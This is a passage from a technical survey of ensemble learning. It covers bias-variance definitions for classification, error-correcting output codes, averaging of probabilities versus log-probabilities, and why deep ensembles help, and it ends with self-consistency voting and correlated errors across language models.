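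Under Domingos's definition, voting with two classes leaves bias unchanged, as averaging does under squared error, because the vote keeps the members' most common prediction. Under Kohavi and Wolpert's definition, voting changes bias because, unlike averaging, it moves the expected prediction, here from 0.6 to 0.83.

The disagreement grows with the number of classes. James simulated a problem with 26 overlapping classes and ten training examples per class. Even the best possible classifier would have erred on 23.1 percent of cases. A single decision tree erred on 33.5 percent, bagging on 29.7 percent, and error-correcting output coding with trees on 29.3 percent. His results give these changes from the single tree, in percentage points:

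| Definitions | Bagging: bias | Bagging: variance | Coding: bias | Coding: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietterich and Kong | −4.5 | +0.7 | −4.8 | +0.6 |
| Breiman | −0.5 | −3.3 | −1.2 | −2.9 |
| Kohavi and Wolpert | −0.1 | −3.7 | −1.1 | −3.0 |
| James (effects) | −0.7 | −3.1 | −1.7 | −2.4 |

Under Dietterich and Kong's definitions, bagging lowers only bias, and under the other three it lowers mostly variance. Suppose a tree picks the right class for some case 45 percent of the time and scatters its other answers over many wrong classes. The right class is the most common answer, so a large vote of independent trees would nearly always be correct. But more than half of the single trees are wrong, so Dietterich and Kong count the case as biased. Voting then appears to remove bias, although the most common answer was already right. James also objected that their definitions ignore noise,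 which inflates the bias. Neither problem arises with two classes and no noise.

Jerome Friedman took another approach in 1997. According to Domingos, he related 0-1 loss to the squared-error bias and variance of the estimated class probabilities, and did not define bias and variance for 0-1 loss itself. This makes sense because a two-class decision depends only on whether the estimate is above or below one half. Suppose the true probability of + is 0.9, and the estimates are normally distributed around 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The squared bias is large, at 0.09, yet only about 16 percent of the estimates lead to the wrong decision. Halving the standard deviation cuts that share to about 2 percent without changing the bias. If the estimates center on 0.4 instead, halving the standard deviation raises the share of wrong decisions from about 84 to 98 percent.

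Friedman also expected nearest-neighbor classifiers, which predict the majority label of the k closest training examples, to benefit from very large values of k, because these lower the variance. Domingos found the opposite on his 30 data sets, where raising k from 1 to 21 increased the bias by an average of 4.9 points and reduced the variance by only 0.8.

### How error-correcting codes lower bias

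Error-correcting output coding lowered bias more than bagging did under all four definitions of bias in James's simulation. The method gives each class a string of bits, called a codeword, and trains one two-class model to predict each bit. On Dietterich and Kong's six-class problem the codewords had 32 bits, so 32 models each separated one group of classes from the rest. The method assigns a new case to the class whose codeword differs from the 32 predicted bits in the fewest places. If every pair of codewords differs in at least 15 bits, any seven models can be wrong without changing the answer.

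Models in an ordinary vote tend to share systematic mistakes, but those in an error-correcting output code solve different problems, because each separates a different group of classes from the rest. Kong and Dietterich showed in 1995 that the bias errors of the code's models can be largely uncorrelated, which allows the code to correct many of them. In *Why Error-Correcting Output Coding Works* (1994), they had named another important factor, the nearly random behavior of tree algorithms near the root.

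Dietterich and Kong then combined the two methods by training 200 bagged trees for each bit. On the six-class problem, this lowered the bias from 1,788 errors to 1,562 and the variance from 1,046 to 845. The total was 2,407 errors, compared with 2,648 for bagging alone and 2,646 for coding alone, but every prediction required 6,400 trees. Because the problem has six classes, some of the fall in bias may come from cases where the right class was already the most common answer. This probably doesn't explain the whole fall, since bagging would benefit in the same way, and bagging alone raised the bias.

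### Averaging probabilities or their logarithms

Neural networks and many other classifiers output a probability for each class, and training usually minimizes cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the right class. A model that gives the right class a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.22, and one that gives it 0.6 has a loss of 0.51. Unlike 0-1 loss, cross-entropy has a clean bias-variance decomposition. Its central prediction comes from averaging the logarithms of the members' probabilities, exponentiating the results, and rescaling them to add up to one, rather than from averaging the probabilities directly.

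Gupta, Smith and colleagues (2022) showed in *Ensembling over Classifiers* that an ensemble's effect on bias depends on what it averages. If it averages log-probabilities, the textbook proof that averaging leaves bias unchanged also works on the logarithmic scale. The expected logarithm of the ensemble's prediction equals that of a single member, apart from a constant that disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, so the central prediction and the bias stay the same. Most ensembles of neural networks average the probabilities instead, which shifts the central prediction and can raise or lower the bias.

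In their example, there are two classes, and a trained model is equally likely to predict (0.8, 0.2) or (0.6, 0.4). Working out the terms for one model and for an ensemble of two gives:

| | One member | Two members, probabilities averaged | Two members, log-probabilities averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias if class 1 is right | 0.342 | 0.349 | 0.342 |
| Bias if class 2 is right | 1.238 | 1.221 | 1.238 |
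| Variance | 0.025 | 0.012 | 0.012 |

Both methods halve the variance. Averaging probabilities also lowers the central prediction for class 1 from 0.710 to 0.705, which raises the bias by 0.007 if class 1 is right and lowers it by 0.017 if class 2 is right. Over many such cases, the bias falls if the members are overconfident, meaning class 1 is right less than about 71 percent of the time, and rises if they aren't.

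Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, add that the ensemble's cross-entropy never exceeds the average of its members' losses. Any increase in bias is therefore smaller than the fall in variance, as in the table.

Gupta and colleagues tested both kinds of averaging on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar image set with 100 classes instead of 10. They built the ensembles from wide residual networks, a common type of image classifier, that differed only in their random seeds. As the ensembles grew, the bias stayed essentially constant with log-probability averaging but fell with probability averaging. The variance fell by similar amounts under both methods, so averaging probabilities gave the lower total loss on both data sets. Even with probability averaging, the variance fell much more than the bias.

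### What one training set hides

Those measurements come from networks all trained on the same images. Gupta and colleagues proved that such estimates always overstate the bias and understate the variance by the same amount, which for squared error is the sampling variance. A single training set doesn't show how the average prediction would change with another one, so the calculation counts error due to that particular set as bias.

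To measure the distortion, Gupta and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 into 50 separate training sets of 1,000 images, and then into 20 sets of 2,500. Training on all the separate sets gave them the true bias and variance for those sizes, which they compared with estimates from single sets. Bootstrap estimates, which resample one training set, came much closer to the true values than estimates from networks that differed only in their seeds, but still overstated the bias and understated the variance. The true values for the full data set are unknown, but Gupta and colleagues think it plausible that bias is the larger part.

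Averaging probabilities probably does reduce bias, since averaging log-probabilities on the same images left the bias estimate almost unchanged. The size of the remaining bias is much less certain.

### Mixing different kinds of model

Everything so far assumes that the members come from one training procedure. Gupta and colleagues also built ensembles from networks of three depths (28, 40 and 52 layers), choosing each member's depth at random. On CIFAR-100, these ensembles had much lower bias and somewhat higher variance than single-depth ensembles. The bias fell by more than the variance rose, so the mixed ensembles beat ensembles of 40-layer networks with about the same number of parameters. Mixing three widths also lowered the bias and raised the variance, but the total loss was about the same as with a single intermediate width. Varying regularization and other training settings had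 the same effect on bias and variance.

Wood and colleagues explain how mixing can lower bias. They proved that, for any loss with a clean decomposition,

**expected ensemble loss = noise + average bias + average variance − diversity**

The bias and variance terms are averages over the individual members. Diversity is the members' expected loss measured against the ensemble's prediction. For squared error, it is Krogh and Vedelsby's ambiguity averaged over training sets. The formula requires combining the members in a way that suits the loss, by averaging their predictions for squared error and their log-probabilities for cross-entropy.

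Adding more trees to a bagged ensemble of regression trees that predicted California house prices did not change the trees' average bias and variance, and diversity accounted for the whole improvement. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, bagged networks with 20 hidden units were more diverse than those with 100, but the larger networks performed better because their average bias and variance were lower.

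The formula uses the average bias of the members, which can differ from the bias of the ensemble. Wood and colleagues call the gap "disparity":

**ensemble bias = average bias − disparity**

Disparity measures how far the members' central predictions lie from the ensemble's central prediction. It is zero if all the members come from one procedure, which is the textbook result. If the members come from procedures with different central predictions, disparity is positive, and the ensemble's bias is lower than the members' average bias.

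For example, suppose the true value is 10. Models from family P predict 8 on average, models from family Q predict 13, and every model has a variance of 4. With independent members and squared error, ensembles of two compare as follows:

| Members | Squared bias | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two from P | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Two from Q | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| One from each | 0.25 | 2 | 2.25 |
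| Each drawn from P or Q at random | 0.25 | 5.13 | 5.38 |

When the ensemble takes one member from each family, the members' average squared bias is 6.5, and subtracting the disparity of 6.25 leaves 0.25. Such an ensemble reduces bias under the textbook's definition because its members have different expected predictions. The last row resembles Gupta and colleagues' experiments. Picking the family at random keeps the bias low, but the difference between families then counts as variance, which a larger ensemble would average away.

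Mixing guarantees only that the squared bias is below the members' average, which can still be higher than the best family's. If Q's models predicted 6 on average instead of 13, both families would predict too low. The mixed ensemble's squared bias would be 9, below the average of 10 but above P's 4. Mixing works best when the families err in different directions, which the theorem does not ensure.

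For 0-1 loss, Wood and colleagues proved that the effect of diversity depends on the true label, however the members are combined. In the voting example, the same disagreement among 21 members lowers the error by 0.23 on the mostly-right input and raises it by 0.23 on the mostly-wrong one. Wood and colleagues therefore measure the effects of bias, variance and diversity on the error, following an approach that James developed with Trevor Hastie. On MNIST, random forests had a higher error than bagging with few trees and a lower error with many. Single trees had a much higher variance effect in the forests, but greater diversity made up for this in the larger ensembles. The forest trees also had a very slightly lower average bias effect than the bagged trees, which Wood and colleagues attribute to the forest trees' ability to avoid noisy features.

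## Which of the three reasons applies to large neural networks?

In the 1990s, neural networks were one of Dietterich's examples of the computational reason. Training could end in a poor local minimum of the loss, which measures error on the training examples. Combining runs from different random starting weights would make up for the bad runs.

Large modern networks rarely fail in this way. In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) trained image classifiers that all reached about 100 percent training accuracy, regardless of the random seed used to set their starting weights. Averaging the outputs of ten ResNet-28-2 networks still raised test accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 76.4 percent for a single network to 81.1 percent.

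If every search succeeds, the gain from ensembling can't come from avoiding failed searches. It could be statistical, because many different functions fit the training data perfectly and the random seed determines which one training finds.

### Different seeds reach different functions

In 2017, Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed deep ensembles, groups of networks with the same design, trained on the same data from different starting weights. They found that giving each network its own bootstrap sample, as bagging does, was unnecessary and could hurt performance. In *Deep Ensembles: A Loss Landscape Perspective* (2019), Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan tried to explain why random starts are enough.

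They trained three networks on CIFAR-10, with test accuracies of 64, 71 and 90 percent, and repeated some tests on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They compared networks trained from different starting weights with snapshots of a single network taken during training. The snapshots had similar weights and made similar predictions. The separately trained networks had almost unrelated weights and disagreed on far more images, though their accuracy was about the same.

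Moving a finished network's weights in random directions, or switching off some of its units at random, produces variation with less computation than training separate networks. At similar accuracy, networks from separate starts disagreed more than any of these variants did. Fort and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 networks on photographs of house numbers, which were very unlike their training images. They measured the spread of five sets of predictions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the predictions are all identical. The divergence was 0.384 for separate starts, 0.153 for snapshots of one run, and 0.155 for moves in random directions.

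However, separate starts don't make the networks' errors independent. Two networks that are each right on 90 percent of images in ten classes would disagree on about 19 percent of images if their errors were unrelated. Fort and colleagues calculated this limit for their own networks, and even those trained from separate starts disagreed less often than the limit.

The loss rises in the middle of a straight line between the weights of two trained networks, but earlier researchers had found curved paths along which it stays low. So the loss also doesn't behave like a set of separate pits of different depths. Fort and colleagues built such a path between two of their networks. Accuracy stayed nearly constant along it, but networks at different points made different predictions.

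These results support the statistical reason more than the computational one, because the runs end at different functions that fit about equally well, like the nine features that all matched the seven training examples. Fort and colleagues don't classify the gain this way, but they start from the observation that many settings of the weights can explain a finite training set equally well. Their two smaller networks trained for only 10 and 40 passes through the data and probably didn't fit it perfectly, which makes them a less direct test of this explanation than Allen-Zhu and Li's networks.

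A seed usually determines both the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Fort and colleagues found that both made predictions differ, but the starting weights mattered more. According to *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024), networks with different seeds reliably end in different basins, or regions of low loss. If runs share the early part of training and only then receive their data in different orders, the loss can stay low along a straight line between their final weights. The seed therefore seems to have most of its effect early in training.

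### Networks that each learn some of the useful features

Allen-Zhu and Li proposed an explanation of what the seed changes. Suppose that 80 percent of car photographs show both wheels and headlights, 10 percent show only wheels, and 10 percent show only headlights. The other class also has two typical features. Early in training, a network learns one of the two car features, depending on its starting weights. If it learns wheels, it can classify 90 percent of the cars. Once the network classifies an image correctly and confidently, that image hardly affects the weights. The remaining images are too few to teach the network about headlights, so it memorizes them by their noise. It ends with 100 percent accuracy on the training data and 90 percent on new images.

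Some networks learn to recognize cars by their headlights, and others learn a different feature. If a network is equally likely to learn either feature, the chance that ten networks all learn the same one is 2 · (½)¹⁰, or 1 in 512. When a car shows only its headlights, the networks that learned headlights give it a high score and the others give it a score near zero, so the average is right. Allen-Zhu and Li proved a version of this for two-layer networks, in which the ensemble's error was at most about a fiftieth of a single network's.

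They also compared the ensemble with two alternatives. One was to train the sum of the ten networks together, as a single large model. The other was knowledge distillation, which trains one network of the original size to reproduce the ensemble's output probabilities (such as 90 percent cat and 10 percent car) instead of the labels. The accuracies were:

| Model and data | One model | Average of ten | Sum of ten, trained together | One model copying the ensemble |
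|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-28-2, CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 81.1% | 73.2% | 79.0% |
| ResNet-28-2, CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 96.3% | 95.0% | 96.2% |
| Linear model on fixed random features, CIFAR-10 | 69.2% | 73.3% | 74.7% | 68.8% |

In the last row, random starting weights fix the features in advance, and training only chooses how to combine them. Averaging ten such models provides ten times as many features, and training the ten models together works even better. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the gain comes from the larger set of features, which amounts to Dietterich's representational reason.

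Networks that learn their own features behave differently. Training the sum of the networks jointly gave lower accuracy than training a single network, so a larger model alone doesn't explain the ensemble's gain. Distilling the ensemble into a single network kept 56 percent of that gain on CIFAR-100 and 85 percent on CIFAR-10. The hypothesis space of one network therefore contains much better functions than ordinary training finds. In Dietterich's terms, these functions are outside the effective hypothesis space.

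The car example combines the statistical and computational reasons. Part of the problem is a lack of data, because with many more photographs that show only headlights, the network would have to learn that feature. The problem is also computational, because most of the existing photographs already show headlights, and a training method that kept learning from images it had already classified could use them. Matching the example to these two reasons is an inference, but Allen-Zhu and Li present their mechanism as a new one that traditional theorems about ensembles don't cover.

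They also reject the view that deep ensembles work by reducing variance. One of their arguments is that test accuracy on CIFAR-100 varies by only 0.1 to 0.4 points between seeds. But networks with identical accuracy can misclassify different images, which also counts as variance. In the car example, every network has 90 percent accuracy, yet half of them fail on any photograph that shows only headlights.

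Their experiments on artificial data are a stronger argument. When the inputs followed a normal distribution, or a mixture of several, averaging networks with different seeds generally didn't improve accuracy, even though accuracy varied more between seeds than it did on real images. So for an ensemble to help, the data must have a suitable structure as well as the networks having different starting weights. They also trained new networks on an eighth of the channels in an intermediate layer of a trained network. This lowered a single network's accuracy by 5.3 points but the ensemble's by only 1.6, which suggests that the channels contain several usable sets of features and that different networks pick up different ones.

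### Can one larger network replace an ensemble?

Allen-Zhu and Li's results suggest that a wider network can match an ensemble of narrower ones. On CIFAR-100, a single ResNet-28-10, which is five times as wide as a ResNet-28-2, reached 81.5 percent accuracy, slightly more than an ensemble of ten ResNet-28-2s. Averaging ten of the wider networks raised accuracy to 84.7 percent.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, compared an ensemble of four small networks with one wider network on individual images. On CIFAR-10, both had a Brier score of about 0.084, where the Brier score is the squared error of the predicted class probabilities and lower is better. For each image, they calculated how much the ensemble and the wide network each improved on a single small network. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81, and 0.76 on a second set of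 test images collected later, so the ensemble and the wide network mostly helped on the same images.

Abe and colleagues also tested researchers' belief that ensembles are more reliable on data unlike their training data, using 137 CIFAR-10 models and 78 ImageNet models. A single model's accuracy on the usual test images predicts its accuracy on altered or newly collected images quite well. Ensembles followed the same trend, including ensembles of different network designs, so they did about as well on unfamiliar images as a single model with the same ordinary accuracy would. Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembles as a simple way to improve a network, since training one network that matches an ensemble isn't always easy.

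The small networks may be unable to express something that both a combination of them and a wider network can, which would be Dietterich's representational reason. But wide networks also vary less from seed to seed, so lower variance could explain the results equally well. Abe and colleagues don't use Dietterich's terms, and their comparison can't separate the two explanations.

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, studied the question in random-feature models, which are simple enough to analyze. A model with D features computes D random functions of the input and learns only their weights. If D is larger than the number of training examples, many sets of weights fit the data exactly, and training picks the smallest. Dern and colleagues argue that an infinite ensemble of such models makes the same predictions as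 one infinitely wide model. For finite sizes, they compare an ensemble of M models with D features each to one model with M · D features. The two have the same expected prediction, and each has about 1/M the variance of a single model with D features, so their errors should be nearly equal.

According to their theorem, the match is exact for any width above the number of training examples, but this can fail for narrow models. Suppose there is one training example with the answer 1, and each feature is 1 or 2 there with equal probability. At a new point, features that were 1 become 4, and features that were 2 become −2. An infinitely wide model predicts 0 there, because the products 1 · 4 and 2 · (−2) cancel. A model with two features predicts 4 a quarter of the time, −1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so an infinite ensemble of such models predicts 0.75. With 100 features per model,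 the ensemble's prediction falls to about 0.01. The result is therefore a good approximation for wide models.

Their experiments were consistent with this. On California house prices, ensembles of networks with 256 units in each layer did about as well as single networks with the same total number of parameters. But ensembles of networks too narrow to fit their training data did not converge to the large model.

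*Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget* (2020) reports that splitting one wide image network into several thinner, independent ones of the same total size improves performance once the memory budget is large enough. If this gain depends on different networks learning different features, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's account, random-feature models can't reproduce it. The theory of Dern and colleagues covers the variance that comes from limited width. In that setting, an ensemble has a representational gain over one of its members, but a wider model provides the same gain.

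### When the members stop disagreeing

The size of the gain also depends on how often the members disagree. Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, measure the gain from voting as a share of the members' average error. They compare this with the disagreement-error ratio, which is the rate at which two random members disagree, divided by the average error. Under a mild condition, with two classes,

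**disagreement-error ratio ≥ relative gain ≥ disagreement-error ratio − 1**

Voting can lower the members' average error rate by at most the rate at which two random members disagree. Suppose the most popular answer on some input has a share p of the members. A random member then differs from the vote with probability 1 − p. Two random members agree with probability equal to the sum of the squared shares of all the answers, which is at most p, so they disagree with probability at least 1 − p. The vote can correct a member only where it differs from that member, and that happens no more often than two members disagree. If members err on 10 percent of cases and disagree with each other on 4 percent, voting can't bring the error below 6 percent.

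Theisen and colleagues trained ensembles of five image networks on CIFAR-10, varying the width and the training settings. Ensembles whose members fit the training data perfectly had lower ratios, often below 1, and gained much less from voting. The same was true of 25 BERT language models, each fine-tuned on seven small text-classification tasks. Networks sampled by a Bayesian method that doesn't fit the training data exactly had ratios above 1 and gained much more. For bagged random-feature models, the gain peaked at the size where the models could barely fit the training data, then fell as they grew.

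Random forests were the exception. Their gain from ensembling stayed constant after the trees could fit the training data perfectly, because trees stop growing at that point, while a neural network can keep getting wider.

Allen-Zhu and Li's networks also fit their training data perfectly, and voting removed only about 20 percent of the error on CIFAR-100 and 23 percent on CIFAR-10. In Dietterich's 1999 test on letter recognition, 200 bagged trees had 55 percent less error than a single ordinary tree. Large networks seem to share most of their mistakes across seeds, and neither the statistical nor the computational reason explains how an ensemble could remove shared mistakes. This is an interpretation of the ratios, which Theisen and colleagues relate to training error rather than to Dietterich's reasons.

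### Many answers from one language model

A language model picks each piece of text at random, according to probabilities, so it can give different answers to the same question. Self-consistency, a method from 2022, samples many answers with their reasoning and returns the most common final answer. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on grade-school math problems from 56.5 to 74.4 percent.

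The members of this ensemble are answers sampled from one trained model, so the differences among them don't come from training. The reasoning varies between samples and can go wrong at different steps. The method therefore resembles Dietterich's computational reason, because each sample is a new search for the answer that may fail. This is an analogy, and the usual explanation relies on the law of large numbers instead.

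With enough samples, the vote returns the model's most likely answer, so it can be right even if the right answer comes up in less than half of the samples. Suppose the right answer comes up in 30 percent of samples. If the other 70 percent are spread evenly over ten wrong answers, each gets 7 percent, and the right answer almost always wins. But if one wrong answer comes up in 45 percent of samples, the right answer wins a vote of 64 samples only about 8 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for a single sample.

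Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often voting does worse than a single answer on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered every question 64 times. On 56.6 percent of the questions for Qwen and 65.7 percent for Llama, the vote was less likely to be right than a single answer. Average accuracy still rose, though only from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for Llama, because a few large gains outweighed many losses. Even where the samples agreed most, the most common answer was right only 52.5 percent of the time for Qwen and 28.6 percent for Llama.

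These are weak models on hard questions. Models that reason at length before answering are more accurate, but their mistakes are also more consistent. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this with two sizes of Qwen3, a model whose reasoning mode users can switch on or off without changing the weights. The tests covered five sets of math, science and general-knowledge questions, with eight samples per question. Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same question are identical:

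**Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))**

Here n is the number of wrong answers to the question, and nₐ is how many of them give the answer a. For six wrong samples, the value is 1 if all give the same answer, 0.4 if they split evenly between two answers, and 0 if all differ. Reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons, for instance from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. On the four-option science questions, it rose from 0.61 to 0.74, while random wrong choices would give 1/3.

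The models made fewer mistakes with reasoning on, so the mistakes in the two modes came from different sets of questions. When Althoubi compared only the questions that both modes got wrong at least twice, reasoning still raised the chance in all nine comparisons.

More consistent mistakes should make voting less useful, but reasoning also cut the share of questions on which most samples were wrong from 37 to 14 percent. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of the error of a single answer, both for models with reasoning and for those without. The gain in percentage points was larger without reasoning (3.5 against 1.1), but only because those models had more errors to remove. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) describes a similar pattern in earlier work, where the gain from voting shrank as a model's single-answer accuracy improved. Weighting the votes by signs of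 confidence was not significantly better than a simple majority vote in any of 280 combinations of weighting method, model and data set.

If we treat each sample as a draw from a fixed procedure, the error that remains after voting over samples corresponds to statistical bias. It resembles the error of the greedy tree that always splits on the misleading feature.

### How alike are the mistakes of different models?

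Research on image classifiers gave some reason to expect that combining different models would make ensembles more useful. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) compared training methods for image models and found that the more the methods differed, the less correlated the models' errors were. Networks trained on different data sets had the least similar errors.

Language models from different companies share more mistakes than this suggests. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 33 percent by chance, and 42 percent of the time on the second, compared with 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more.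 More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. Kim and colleagues note that Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a different measure of similarity.

High confidence doesn't rule out shared mistakes. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), all four models tested, from two companies, were wrong on the same 6 of 46 science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude models also tended to be confident in the wrong answers they shared. The sample is small, and at least one comparison was not statistically significant.

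The variance formula can express this overlap as a number of independent votes. The average of B predictions with correlation r has as much variance as the average of

**B / (1 + (B − 1)r)**

independent ones. As B grows, this number approaches 1/r. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies the formula to nine models that judged the same 1,000 or so cases. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine models worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1 percent of the cases, where independent errors would have led to less than one such case in total.

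*SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar result for 21 judges, each a combination of model and prompt, that checked product data for online shops. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family of models and 0.34 between judges from different families, and the 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could raise this only to about 2.8. The panel still did better than each of its members.

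### The limit on any vote

Pairwise correlations don't show how often every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that a vote can return only an answer that at least one member gave, so its accuracy can't exceed the share of questions that at least one member gets right. This also limits the representational reason, because although a vote can produce a new function, as the three staircases did, it can answer a question correctly only if at least one member does.

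Suppose every model fails on the same 5 percent of questions, and each errs independently on 20 percent of the rest. Three models then all fail on 5.8 percent of questions, and 67 models still all fail on 5 percent. Chen found shared failures of this kind among 67 models from 21 providers, including the leading models of mid-2026. All 67 were wrong on 5.2 percent of open-ended math problems, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only about 2 percent. The estimate of 5.2 percent rests on 17 questions, so its margin of error is wide, but the pattern recurred on harder math problems and on programming tasks.

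The table gives this ceiling for some of Chen's tasks, together with a test of Colombian law from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026):

| Task | Models | Best single model | At least one model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition math | 67 | 83.6% | 94.8% |
| Programming | 18 | 82.5% | 92.1% |
| Science, multiple choice | 52 | 84.6% | 100% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 90.5% | 98.4% |

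The 100 percent on science questions is partly due to guessing, since a large group of models is likely to include one that picks the right option by luck. When Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions and asked for free-form answers, every model failed on the same 10.

Majority votes fall well short of these ceilings. On Colombian law, the majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, 6 points below the best model. When models failed on a question, on average 87 percent of them picked the same wrong option. Chen tried all 455 groups of three from 15 models. On average, their majority votes did 10 points worse than the best of the three on a hard benchmark and 2 points worse on an easier mix.

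Combining different models worked better when their quality was similar. Chen chose six models with accuracies between 74 and 86.5 percent. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for different models and 0.80 for repeated samples from the best one. With three answers each, the mixed group beat the repeated samples by an average of 2.7 points. Across 60 splits of the samples into estimation and test sets, the gain ranged from 1 to 5 points. On competition math, where the correlation between different models was 0.59, the gain was 2 points and not statistically significant.

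Chen doesn't discuss which of Dietterich's reasons applies. His results fit the statistical reason best, because a vote protects against a bad choice among models that seem equally good. When tests have identified a clearly better model, that protection has little value, and the weaker models can outvote it.
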